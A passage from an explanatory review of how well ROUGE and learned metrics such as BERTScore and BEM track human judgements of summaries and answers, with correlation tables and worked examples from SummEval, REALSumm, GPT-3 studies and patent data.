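The raters may also be partly responsible for the low figures. A later study by some of the same researchers had non-experts and experts rate one set of summaries, and found a correlation of about zero between the two groups' ratings. If the 2019 ratings were similarly unreliable, no metric could have matched them closely, even with better references.

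### Counting facts from the reference

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, used a more concrete rating task. They broke each CNN/DailyMail reference into short facts, about 10.5 on average, and asked four crowd workers which facts a reader could infer from the candidate summary. For example, the reference for a football report yielded 13 facts. The workers found seven of them in the summary by BART, a pretrained model, including that Bayern Munich beat Porto and won 6–1, but not that the team's manager was Pep Guardiola. The summary therefore scored 7/13, or 0.54.

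The study covered 100 articles and 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. After the researchers removed the least reliable worker's answers, Krippendorff's α was 0.66. They called the collection REALSumm.

They then repeated earlier comparisons of metrics on data from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which ran summarisation evaluations after DUC, and found that many of the conclusions did not hold on CNN/DailyMail. On TAC, the best metrics were MoverScore, which compares texts by learned word representations, and JS-2, which compares bigram frequencies. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 did best overall, and the other two had correlations of only about 0.1 with human scores for the extractive systems.

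This is a good result for ROUGE, but the rating method favoured it. The workers checked for content from the same single reference that ROUGE used, and Bhandari and colleagues used the recall version of ROUGE, so the human and automatic scores both measured recall against that reference. Dai and colleagues describe later work in which reference-based metrics tracked ratings better when the raters had also seen a reference, and sometimes correlated negatively with ratings by people who had not. They also cite an experiment in which annotators gave a summary lower marks when it appeared beside a reference, even the wrong one.

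Bhandari and colleagues also tested how the correlations changed when they kept only the systems that people had scored highest. Among abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with the human scores. When abstractive and extractive systems were mixed, every metric's correlation fell as fewer systems were kept, and some became negative. This may be because errors that depended on a system's style did not average out, as in the comparison of InstructGPT with systems trained to give short answers.

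Single summaries are usually harder to score than whole systems, but Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite for most metrics on the extractive systems. MoverScore had a correlation of 0.05 across systems and 0.74 across summaries of the same article. This is probably because the systems were about equally good on average, so there was little difference between them to measure, while their summaries of any one article could differ a great deal.

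### Separate ratings for four qualities

Recalling a reference's facts is only one part of a summary's quality. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked three experts who had written about summarisation to rate summaries from 1 to 5 on relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. Relevance means choosing the important content, and consistency means stating only what the article supports. Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and coherence is how well they fit together.

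The experts rated the outputs of 16 neural systems for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The researchers computed ROUGE against each article's original reference and ten more that people had written for *Neural Text Summarization*. The table gives system-level Kendall's τ and includes two measures that do not use a reference.

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
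| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

If there are no ties, a metric puts a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of systems in the same order as people do. ROUGE-1 agreed with the experts on about 71% of pairs for relevance, and ROUGE-L on about 54% for coherence. Guessing would give 50%. A random ranking of 16 systems has a τ beyond ±0.36 about one time in twenty, so chance could explain all of ROUGE-L's figures and all three figures for coherence.

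The low figures for coherence make sense, because ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 hardly depend on sentence order. The high figures for consistency are more surprising, since changing one word can make a summary false and barely lower its score. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that copying explains them. Most of these systems copied long passages from the article, and a copied passage is usually accurate. The table supports this explanation, because the average length of a system's copied passages predicted consistency better than any of the three ROUGE scores did.

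If copying explains this, ROUGE should fail when a summary is inconsistent for some other reason. Dai and colleagues describe a test of this in which Ernst and colleagues damaged summaries by replacing people's names with others from the article, or by putting every verb in its dictionary form. Metrics that had correlated well with consistency and fluency on SummEval failed to detect even these drastic changes.

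The four ratings are also related to each other, so a metric can correlate with one quality because it tracks another. To address this, Ernst and colleagues grouped summaries with nearly equal ratings on one quality and computed the correlations for the other qualities within each group.

### What SummEval's annotators disagreed on

The experts' agreement was poor at first, with an α of 0.41. They then reviewed cases where two experts' scores differed by more than two points, this time seeing each other's scores. This raised α to 0.71. Some of the increase may come from experts moving towards the majority, a risk the researchers acknowledge, although they urged the experts to stay critical.

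The experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence after the second round. Relevance depends on what a reader wants to know, so experts can reasonably differ on it. ROUGE should also measure relevance better than it measures other qualities, because a reference is one person's selection of the important content.

Five crowd workers also rated each summary, and their agreement (α) was 0.49. Their average scores barely correlated with the experts'. They also tended to give similar marks for all four qualities, as if they had formed one overall impression. For example, one summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

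The experts also rated CNN/DailyMail's own references, and the results were poor:

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

The references were bullet points joined into a paragraph, and some included links or teasers for other stories. Experts rated the article's first three sentences above the references on all four ratings. Most papers on CNN/DailyMail reported ROUGE against the original reference alone, so a summary identical to the reference would get a perfect score even though experts preferred the first three sentences.

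### How uncertain the correlations are

A correlation computed over 16 systems might have been quite different with another 16. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew systems and articles at random from the original data, allowing repeats, until they had a new collection of the same size, then recomputed the correlation. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

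| Data | Systems | Articles or article sets | 95% interval for ROUGE-2's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | 58 | 48 | 0.49 to 0.74 | 13% to 26% |
| SummEval, relevance | 16 | 100 | −0.09 to 0.84 | 9% to 54% |

The interval for SummEval is so wide that the metric could be either excellent or useless. The researchers think the true value is unlikely to be at either end, but the data can't narrow the range much further. They also cite a 2013 estimate that ROUGE put about 37% of pairs of top systems in the wrong order on the TAC data from 2008 to 2011.

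The number of systems is a bigger problem than the number of articles. Deutsch and colleagues tested their intervals by repeatedly splitting the data into two halves with different systems and articles, then checking whether an interval from one half contained the system-level correlation from the other. For one metric based on question answering, intervals that allowed for a change of both systems and articles contained that correlation 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. Nominal 95% intervals that allowed only for a change of articles contained it 58% to 70% of the time.

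REALSumm produced higher correlations and narrower intervals than SummEval, even though both use CNN/DailyMail. The researchers attributed this to how the articles were chosen. SummEval's were picked at random, whereas Bhandari and colleagues used automatic scores to pick a range of easy and hard cases for REALSumm. The rating tasks probably matter too, since REALSumm's raters checked summaries for facts from the reference, while SummEval's experts judged relevance to the article.

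### Systems with similar scores

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) examined whether these correlations describe the comparisons that people actually make. They surveyed 23 recent papers that proposed a new system and tested it on CNN/DailyMail. On a ROUGE-1 scale of 0 to 100, the top two systems in each paper differed by only 0.49 points on average, with gaps ranging from 0.12 to 1.28. In SummEval and REALSumm, by contrast, many pairs of systems are several points apart.

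To measure how ROUGE performs on realistic comparisons, the researchers changed the usual calculation in two ways:

1. Compute each system's average ROUGE score on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people rated. The human average still comes from the 100.
2. List every pair of systems and the difference between their ROUGE scores.
3. Choose a maximum difference, such as 0.5 points, and discard the pairs that exceed it.
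4. Compute Kendall's τ on the remaining pairs.

The first step cuts the variance of the ROUGE averages by about 99%, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of articles, which rises from 100 to 11,490. The step also matches practice, since papers report ROUGE on the full test set. When the researchers resampled only the articles, this step alone narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm.

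The restriction to close pairs had a much larger effect on the correlations themselves:

| Pairs of systems | ROUGE-1's τ on SummEval | ROUGE-1's τ on REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs less than 0.5 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When two systems differed by a typical published improvement, ROUGE-1 predicted which one people preferred about as well as a coin toss. For pairs with large gaps, its correlation with human judgements was nearly perfect.

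An invented example with eight systems shows how both results can hold at once:

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 34.0 | 34.3 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Human rating | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

The eight systems form 28 pairs, four of which are less than 0.5 points apart: A-B, C-D, E-F and G-H. ROUGE orders A-B and E-F correctly but gets the other two wrong, so τ for the close pairs is 0. It orders the other 24 pairs correctly, which brings τ over all 28 pairs to (26 − 2)/28, or 0.86. Pearson's r across the eight systems is 0.99, as high as Lin's best result, but this does not help a researcher choose between systems as close as G and H.

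SummEval's published averages follow a similar pattern. The paper reports both a ROUGE-1 score and an average expert rating of relevance for 15 of the rated systems. Across all 105 pairs of these systems, Kendall's τ between the two measures is 0.39. Three pretrained systems, T5, BART and Pegasus, beat the other 12 on both measures, and without them τ falls to 0.12. In 22 of the 105 pairs, the ROUGE-1 scores are less than 0.5 points apart. The system with the higher ROUGE-1 score has the higher relevance rating in 11 of these pairs and the lower rating in the other 11.

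### The case for ROUGE

Human ratings contain errors too, and these matter most when systems are close. Deutsch and colleagues estimated how much a human ranking of systems would change if people rated a different random sample of articles. With 100 articles, the τ between two human rankings was about 0.80 to 0.85, so they would order 8% to 10% of pairs of systems differently. On REALSumm, where ROUGE-1's τ over all pairs was 0.73, the ROUGE-1 and human rankings differed on about 14% of pairs, which is not much worse.

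Some systems with close ROUGE scores may also be equally good. BART has a ROUGE-1 score of 44.16 and a relevance rating of 4.25, while one version of Pegasus has 44.07 and 4.27. ROUGE puts BART ahead and the human ratings put Pegasus ahead, but a difference of 0.02 on a five-point scale is probably chance. If every close pair were like this, even a perfect metric would barely correlate with the ratings.

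SummEval's averages suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In 13 of the 22 close pairs, the experts' relevance ratings differ by at least 0.3 points, and ROUGE-1 orders only seven of these correctly. For example, copying the article's first three sentences scores 39.94 in ROUGE-1 and 4.14 for relevance, while an abstractive system called Improve-abs scores 39.85 and 3.15. ROUGE-1 ranks the better one first, but by only 0.09 points, when the relevance ratings differ by almost a full point. Larger ROUGE-1 gaps can also mislead. Bottom-Up, another abstractive system, scores 41.24, 1.3 points more than the first three sentences, yet the experts rated it lower on all four qualities.

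SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, but only about a fifth of them, or 24, are within 0.5 points. A τ of 0.08 on 24 pairs means ROUGE ordered 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.4, wide enough to include the 0.45 for all pairs. REALSumm's drop from 0.73 to 0.00 is harder to attribute to chance. Deutsch and colleagues call these their best estimates and warn that firm conclusions may not be possible without more human ratings.

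Selecting pairs by their ROUGE scores also lowers the correlation for any metric that makes errors, just as removing exact matches did for token F1. A low correlation for close pairs therefore doesn't show that ROUGE is worse than other metrics. Most researchers have to decide how much to trust a half-point gain, and the correlation for close pairs helps them do that.

Deutsch and colleagues note that a larger difference, of 5 to 10 points, usually does identify the better system. They also expect a long series of small gains to reflect real progress, even though many of the individual gains may not be real. For a single comparison between systems of similar quality, they recommend putting more effort into human evaluation. They suggest that future collections of human ratings ask people to compare such systems directly, instead of rating many systems of very different quality one at a time.

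## Does ROUGE track the quality of summaries written by language models?

Until about 2022, most systems that researchers scored with ROUGE were trained to summarise on the same datasets that supplied the references. A general-purpose language model given only an article and a request for a summary writes in its own style. Deutsch and colleagues had expected a lead of 5 to 10 ROUGE points to identify the better system, but in comparisons that include language models, the worse system has led by that much or more.

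### GPT-3 against systems trained on the datasets

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared three news summarisation systems in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. They asked the first, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, to summarise each article in a set number of sentences. The second, BRIO, was an existing model that its developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a dataset's articles and reference summaries. The third, T0, had learned many tasks from written prompts, including summarisation on the standard news datasets.

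The human test used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, because GPT-3 might have seen older ones in training. Three crowd workers per article picked the best and worst summaries, and could pick more than one. The workers received no definition of quality, only instructions to think about what they would like to see when browsing the web, check the facts carefully, and mark down summaries with factual errors. The new articles had no reference summaries, so the ROUGE scores come from 500 older articles in each dataset's test set.

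| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | ROUGE-1, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC | ROUGE-1, XSum (BBC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 31.9 | 57% | 15% | 28.8 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.1 | 30% | 29% | 44.2 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.5 | 20% | 56% | 49.7 |

On the BBC articles, ROUGE-1 ranks the three systems in the reverse of the readers' order. All three readers agreed that GPT-3 was best on fewer than 30% of articles, but its lead over the runner-up was at least 20 percentage points on both sets. The preferences and the scores come from different articles, so they can't be used to calculate a correlation for single summaries.

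Length explains part of the gap between GPT-3 and BRIO. GPT-3's summaries of the 2022 CNN articles averaged about 68 words and BRIO's about 58, while the older CNN references average 46. If the lengths were similar on the test set, the formula 2s/(c + r) implies that GPT-3 shared about 18 words with a typical reference and BRIO about 20. Cutting GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's length without losing any shared words would close about 3 points of the 6.6-point gap. On XSum, the same calculation closes 5 points of a 21-point gap, so length doesn't explain most of the difference there.

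The results for T0 suggest the cause is that a system needs training on a dataset's references to score well against them. T0 had trained on CNN, DailyMail and XSum, and beat GPT-3 on all three by 3 to 15 ROUGE-1 points. It had not trained on Newsroom, another news dataset, and scored 1.8 points below GPT-3 there.

### When the reference is worse than the summary

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, collected human ratings and automatic scores for the same systems, so they could correlate the two. They tested ten language models, some both with and without five sample summaries in the prompt, and two fine-tuned systems, BRIO and Pegasus. For 100 articles from each dataset, three crowd workers rated each summary as faithful to the article or not, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The workers also gave low ratings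 to the datasets' own reference summaries.

The table compares these ratings with the system-level Kendall's τ for ROUGE-L. The count of systems that beat the reference comes from the published averages.

| Dataset and quality | Reference's rating | Best system's rating | Systems rated above the reference | ROUGE-L's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 | 4.83 | 12 of 17 | 0.71 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 3.94 | 4.60 | 14 of 18 | 0.72 |
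| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 14 of 18 | 0.54 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 3.20 | 4.30 | 15 of 18 | 0.48 |
| XSum, relevance | 3.00 | 4.34 | 16 of 17 | 0.30 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.97 | 16 of 17 | −0.27 |

Workers compared each XSum reference, which is the article's first sentence, with the rest of the article and judged only 37% of the references faithful. Wang and colleagues had pointed out that details in these first sentences often appear nowhere else in the text.

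ROUGE measures closeness to the reference, so a higher score usually indicates a better summary when every candidate is worse than the reference, but can indicate a worse one when every candidate is better. On XSum, faithfulness was 0.37 for the reference, 0.58 for BRIO and 0.97 for the best GPT-3 model. BRIO was much closer to the reference in faithfulness, so ROUGE will tend to rank it first. When some candidates are better than the reference and others are worse, the two effects partly cancel.

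The six rows fit this account fairly well, since τ is lowest where almost every system beats the reference. But τ is 0.48 for coherence on CNN/DailyMail, where 15 of 18 systems beat the reference, so closeness to a mediocre reference still carries some information. Part of this correlation comes from three versions of GPT-3 without instruction training, which often did not produce a summary when prompted for one. Almost any score would rank them last.

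These three weak versions don't fully explain the τ of 0.72 for relevance. The 18 systems form 153 pairs, and a τ of 0.72 means that ROUGE-L orders about 21 of them wrongly. Even if none of those errors were in the 48 pairs that include a weak version, τ among the other 15 systems would still be 0.59.

Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L still ranked the two fine-tuned systems above the language models, as in the GPT-3 comparison. If it ranked both above all the others, these two systems would account for 10 of the 21 errors. Among the language models alone, a lead of more than 5 ROUGE-L points usually went with better human ratings. ROUGE on CNN/DailyMail was thus a reasonable guide for comparing summaries written in the same style but a poor one across styles, much as token F1 was when InstructGPT was compared with trained question-answering systems.

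One of the study's examples, an article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag, shows the problem. The reference summary begins "Rare tote is so exclusive", never gives the price and doesn't mention Hermès until its last sentence. A version of GPT-3 without instruction training wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world and added a stray question at the end. The instruction-trained version wrote an accurate, coherent summary. A freelance writer also summarised the article for the study. The ROUGE-1 scores below are F1 scores, calculated without stemming and with "a", "an" and "the" kept.

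| Candidate | Against the CNN/DailyMail reference | Against the freelance writer's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without instruction training | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The flawed summary scores higher against the original reference because the summary and that reference copy the same sentence from the article. It still scores higher against the better reference, but only slightly.

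### Better references

Six freelance writers wrote the new references for 50 articles from each dataset. They spent 12 to 15 minutes on each summary and earned $4 for it. When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum with these summaries, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. The systems and the human ratings were unchanged, so the original references had caused the negative correlation.

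Even with better references, a low ROUGE score can reflect a difference in style rather than quality. Crowd workers rated the freelancers' summaries about as highly as the best GPT-3 model's, and in a blind comparison other annotators chose each about equally often. But the model copied longer passages from the article, averaging 12.1 words compared with the freelancers' 2.1. A summary can therefore be as good as its reference and still share few words with it.

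Bad references in a prompt can also make a model's summaries less faithful. When the researchers put five XSum references into the prompt of the best GPT-3 model, the share of its summaries that workers found faithful fell from 97% to 77%, while coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. Copying the references' style made the summaries read better but added unsupported claims.

### How rankings change with the reference

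ROUGE also depends on which of several acceptable references the test set contains. *References Matter* (2025) measured this on two news collections. SummEval has eleven references per article, and DUC 2004 mostly has four, each at most 75 characters long. The researchers added summaries by four newer language models, Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, to those from SummEval's 16 older systems.

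They began by scoring each human summary against the other human summaries of the same article. On SummEval, the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 out of 100. The best and worst human summaries of an article differed by about 35 points of ROUGE-1 on average, while the outputs of all the systems differed by less than 20. CNN/DailyMail's original reference, scored against the ten summaries that crowd workers had written, came below every system's output on nearly all the overlap scores.

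They then drew one reference per article at random, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average Kendall's τ between pairs of these rankings.

| Collection | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 20 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DUC 2004 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A τ of 0.51 means that switching between two equally legitimate sets of references reverses the order of about a quarter of the pairs of systems. This calculation uses no human ratings, but a ranking that changes this much with the references can't reliably match the single human ranking.

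The researchers suspect that DUC's rankings are stable because its summaries are so short, but the gaps between the models' scores may matter more. The highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores of the four language models are 10.3 points apart on DUC, compared with 1.6 on SummEval. DUC also has 489 articles to SummEval's 100, so its average scores depend less on which articles happened to be chosen.

Using more references made the rankings on SummEval more stable. When ROUGE used the best match among the references, it needed five to ten of them to rank as stably as BERTScore, a learned metric, did with one. Averaging ROUGE over the references gave more stable rankings than taking the best match. More references also consistently raised ROUGE's correlation with expert ratings of single summaries, although the correlation stayed weak. Correlations were generally higher at the system level, and most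 metrics improved there with extra references, but best-match ROUGE did not, especially for consistency.

### Genres other than news

The same study collected new ratings for GUMSum, which covers 12 genres and has five references per text, written to detailed guidelines. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the four language models' summaries of 48 texts on SummEval's four qualities. ROUGE's correlation with their ratings of individual summaries was even lower than on SummEval, and adding references either left the correlation unchanged or lowered it slightly. The researchers did not compute a system-level correlation because there were only four systems.

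Poor references are an unlikely explanation here, because the students rated the human summaries almost as highly as the models'. A likelier one is that the summaries hardly differed in quality:

| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models, lowest to highest average | 4.42–4.75 | 4.14–4.61 | 4.68–4.82 | 4.07–4.26 |
| Human references | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

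With so little variation to detect, even a fairly accurate score would have a low correlation, as happens with news systems whose ROUGE scores are nearly equal. GUMSum also differs from SummEval in genre and raters. The drop therefore doesn't show that ROUGE is inherently worse at scoring language models' summaries.

*Information Satisfaction* compared ROUGE with the choices of 20 volunteers who asked questions from their own work, in fields such as medicine and materials science. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each summarised ten research abstracts twice, once with a description of the reader and once without. Across 420 planned comparisons, Krippendorff's α between the reader's choice and the higher-scoring summary was 0.08 for ROUGE-1, 0.12 for ROUGE-2 and 0.03 for ROUGE-L, where 0 is chance agreement. The researchers had no human-written summaries, so they used the joined titles of the ten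 papers as the reference. The result is therefore weak evidence of how ROUGE would perform with a proper reference summary.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 automatic metrics on seven collections of rated summaries from five domains, including news. The table gives Kendall's τ between metric scores and human ratings of accuracy and coverage. Coverage here includes relevance. A dash means the collection has no such rating.

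| Collection | ROUGE-1, accuracy | ROUGE-2, accuracy | BLEU, accuracy | ROUGE-1, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: SummEval | 0.47 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0.20 |
| News: QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.07 | – |
| News: QAGS, XSum | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.11 | – |
| Scientific papers | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.61 | 0.49 |
| Government reports | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Reddit posts | 0.19 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
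| Patents | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.74 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that overlap scores have weak or negative correlations with human judgement. The correlations for ROUGE are weak, but only a few are negative, and none of those is statistically distinguishable from zero. The strong negative correlations are for BLEU.

The rows are not directly comparable. Each QAGS collection contains the output of one system, so its figures must compare individual summaries. The figures for scientific papers and patents appear to compare whole systems, judging by which figures reach statistical significance. Most of the systems also predate modern language models. SummEval's systems are from 2017 to 2019, and the QAGS summaries come from BART and Bottom-Up. The only general-purpose chat model in the survey is GPT-3.5, in the patent collection.

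The study also describes its approach as reference-free, so it probably compared each summary with the source document. That would explain BLEU's correlation of −0.61 on scientific papers. BLEU's brevity penalty is e^(1 − r/c) when a candidate of c words is shorter than a reference of r words. If the reference is a whole paper, the penalty is so steep that BLEU mostly ranks systems by the length of their summaries. A negative correlation would then mean only that the longer summaries were less accurate.

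### The exception of patents

ROUGE-1 correlates at 0.80 with accuracy and 0.74 with coverage, the highest correlations in the survey. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to the fixed terminology of patents. Replacing a term with a near-synonym can change the legal scope of a claim, so a good summary has to keep the original words. One summariser, LongT5, changed the defined term "RIBS" to "bribs", so ROUGE counts one fewer matching word.

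An earlier paper from the same group allows a closer check. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*, had master's students in computing and engineering rate summaries of 30 patents from 1 to 5. The paper reports the same correlations for ROUGE-1 and gives the averages behind them:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall quality |
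|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 0.523 | 0.523 | 2.88 | 2.60 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.431 | 0.412 | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.45 |
| BART | 0.366 | 0.366 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 2.60 |
| LongT5 | 0.297 | 0.268 | 2.08 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| HUPD-T5 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 2.02 | 2.18 | 1.70 |

Five models form ten pairs, and ROUGE-1 ranks nine of them in the same order as the accuracy ratings, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80. A random ordering would match the ratings at least this closely 5 times in 120, and a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.08. The 2024 study reports that the correlation isn't statistically significant. BLEU's correlation of −0.80 in the later paper is no more significant.

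ROUGE-1 gets only one pair wrong, XLNet and GPT-3.5. It scores XLNet well above GPT-3.5, although the students rated GPT-3.5 almost two points higher for overall quality. ROUGE-1 thus puts the four older models in the right order for accuracy but misplaces the only modern language model, much as it did on news.

Copying explains the ranking of the older models at least as well as terminology does. The patents had no human-written summaries, so ROUGE presumably measured overlap with the patent text itself. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are equal for XLNet and BART, so nearly all the matching words occur in the same order as in the patent. *LLM-ReSum* confirms that XLNet, BART and HUPD-T5 mostly copied phrases and whole sentences.

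For a summary copied entirely from the patent, ROUGE-1 depends only on the lengths of the summary and the patent text, as K-F1 does for an answer copied from a passage. If these summaries were pure copies, XLNet's would be about 35% as long as the patent text, BART's 22% and HUPD-T5's 13%. The students may have preferred longer extracts because they cover more of the patent.

If the terminology explanation were right, ROUGE-2 should also do well, because many technical terms are several words long. But ROUGE-2's correlation with accuracy was lower than ROUGE-1's in both papers, at 0.40 in the first and 0.60 in the second. Scientific papers also have fixed terms, but ROUGE-1's correlation with accuracy there was 0.18. Descriptions of computer code must keep the exact names of functions and variables, yet the literature review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reports weak agreement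 between human preferences and both BLEU and ROUGE.

Studies of legal answers provide some evidence that ROUGE tracks quality, though these answers are not summaries. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, found a Pearson correlation of 0.68 between ROUGE and blind human grades on 45 solutions, 15 of them by language models. When a language model graded the answers instead, ROUGE's correlation with its grades ranged from 0.25 to 0.69 across three collections of machine-written solutions to German law problems. Fixed terminology may make shared words more informative, but a comparison of five patent summarisers can't separate its effect from those of copying and length.

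## Do learned metrics do better?

Overlap scores give most synonyms no credit and count every shared word equally. Researchers have tried to correct both faults with neural networks, mostly versions of BERT, which turns each token into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers). The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has a different vector in a text about rivers than in a text about money.

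### Comparing words by their vectors

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the structure of F1 but replaced identical words with similar vectors:

1. Run the reference and the candidate through BERT separately to get a vector for each token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token. It is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
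3. For each reference token, keep its highest similarity to any candidate token. The average of these values is recall.
4. Do the same for each candidate token to get precision.
5. Take the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the reference is "foreign cars" and the candidate is "cheap imported cars", with these invented similarities:

| | cheap | imported | cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **foreign** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
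| **cars** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.8 and 0.9, which average to a recall of 0.85. The highest values in the columns are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, which average to a precision of 0.70. Together they give a BERTScore of 0.77. Token F1 is 0.40, because "cars" is the only shared word. If the similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, BERTScore would equal token F1 for any two texts without repeated words. BERTScore differs from token F1 mainly in giving partial credit for related words.

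An optional weighting gives rare tokens more influence by multiplying each token's contribution by the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. Scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so a second option rescales them by subtracting the average score b of random sentence pairs and dividing by 1 − b. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change any ranking.

BERTScore matched human judgements better than existing metrics in its first tests, which covered machine translation and image captions. It has done worse on answers to questions. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings. The correlations for SQuAD come from Bulian and colleagues, and those for the other datasets come from the 2019 study by Chen and colleagues.

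| Dataset | BERTScore | Best overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.69 (F1) |
| ROPES | 0.45 | 0.59 (F1) |
| NarrativeQA | 0.73 | 0.75 (METEOR) |
| SemEval | 0.41 | 0.64 (METEOR) |

The likely reason is that BERT learns its vectors by predicting hidden words from their context. "Wednesday" and "Thursday" fit into the same sentences, so their vectors are similar. But if the right answer is Wednesday, Thursday is as wrong as any other day. Wrong answers are often of the same type as the right one, and BERTScore gives them partial credit for that.

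Chen and colleagues tried to adapt BERTScore by putting the passage and question in front of each answer before computing the vectors. Its correlation with human judgements rose by about 0.01 on NarrativeQA and SemEval, which was not statistically significant, and fell by about 0.01 on ROPES. They suggested that BERT might need training on question answering first.

### BEM: learning from ratings of SQuAD answers

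BEM, short for BERT matching, is a BERT model that Bulian and colleagues trained to predict whether human raters would call a candidate answer equivalent to the reference. The training data were their 9,090 rated answers to SQuAD's training questions. The model takes the candidate, the reference and the question as input in one text, separated by markers, so it can learn which differences matter for a given question.

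Adding the question to the two answers raised BEM's accuracy on XLNet's answers only slightly, from 89.3% to 90.7%. Adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. The researchers checked 100 examples and found that only 2% or 3% required a close look at the passage, so the model had few chances to learn how to use it.

The next table compares BEM with other metrics on the test part of the rated answers, which excludes exact matches. The tuned cut-off is the one that worked best on the training data. LERC is another trained metric, described below.

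| Metric | Accuracy, cut-off of 0.5 | Accuracy, tuned cut-off | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% | 0.52 |
| F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% | 0.69 |
| LERC | not reported | 80.7% | 0.68 |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% | 0.79 |

BEM's accuracy is within about two points of the 92% agreement between two raters, and it barely changes with the cut-off. Tuning the cut-off for F1 closes half of the gap between F1 and BEM.

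Most of the other half seems to come from BEM's ability to treat added and missing information differently, as the raters do. When the researchers made BEM symmetric like F1, its accuracy fell to 84.6%, less than two points above F1 with a tuned cut-off.

BEM also gives more accurate averages for whole systems, here with exact matches included:

| System | F1 | BEM | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
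| BiDAF | 80.8 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 94.2 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 95.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

BEM's averages are off by 0.3 to 1.4 points and F1's by about 2. With only one reference per question, BEM's averages fall by about 4 points, roughly half as much as F1's. But BEM is no better than F1 at comparing Luke with XLNet, which people rated almost equal. It puts Luke ahead by 1.03 points, slightly more than F1 does.

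### LERC and the MOCHA ratings

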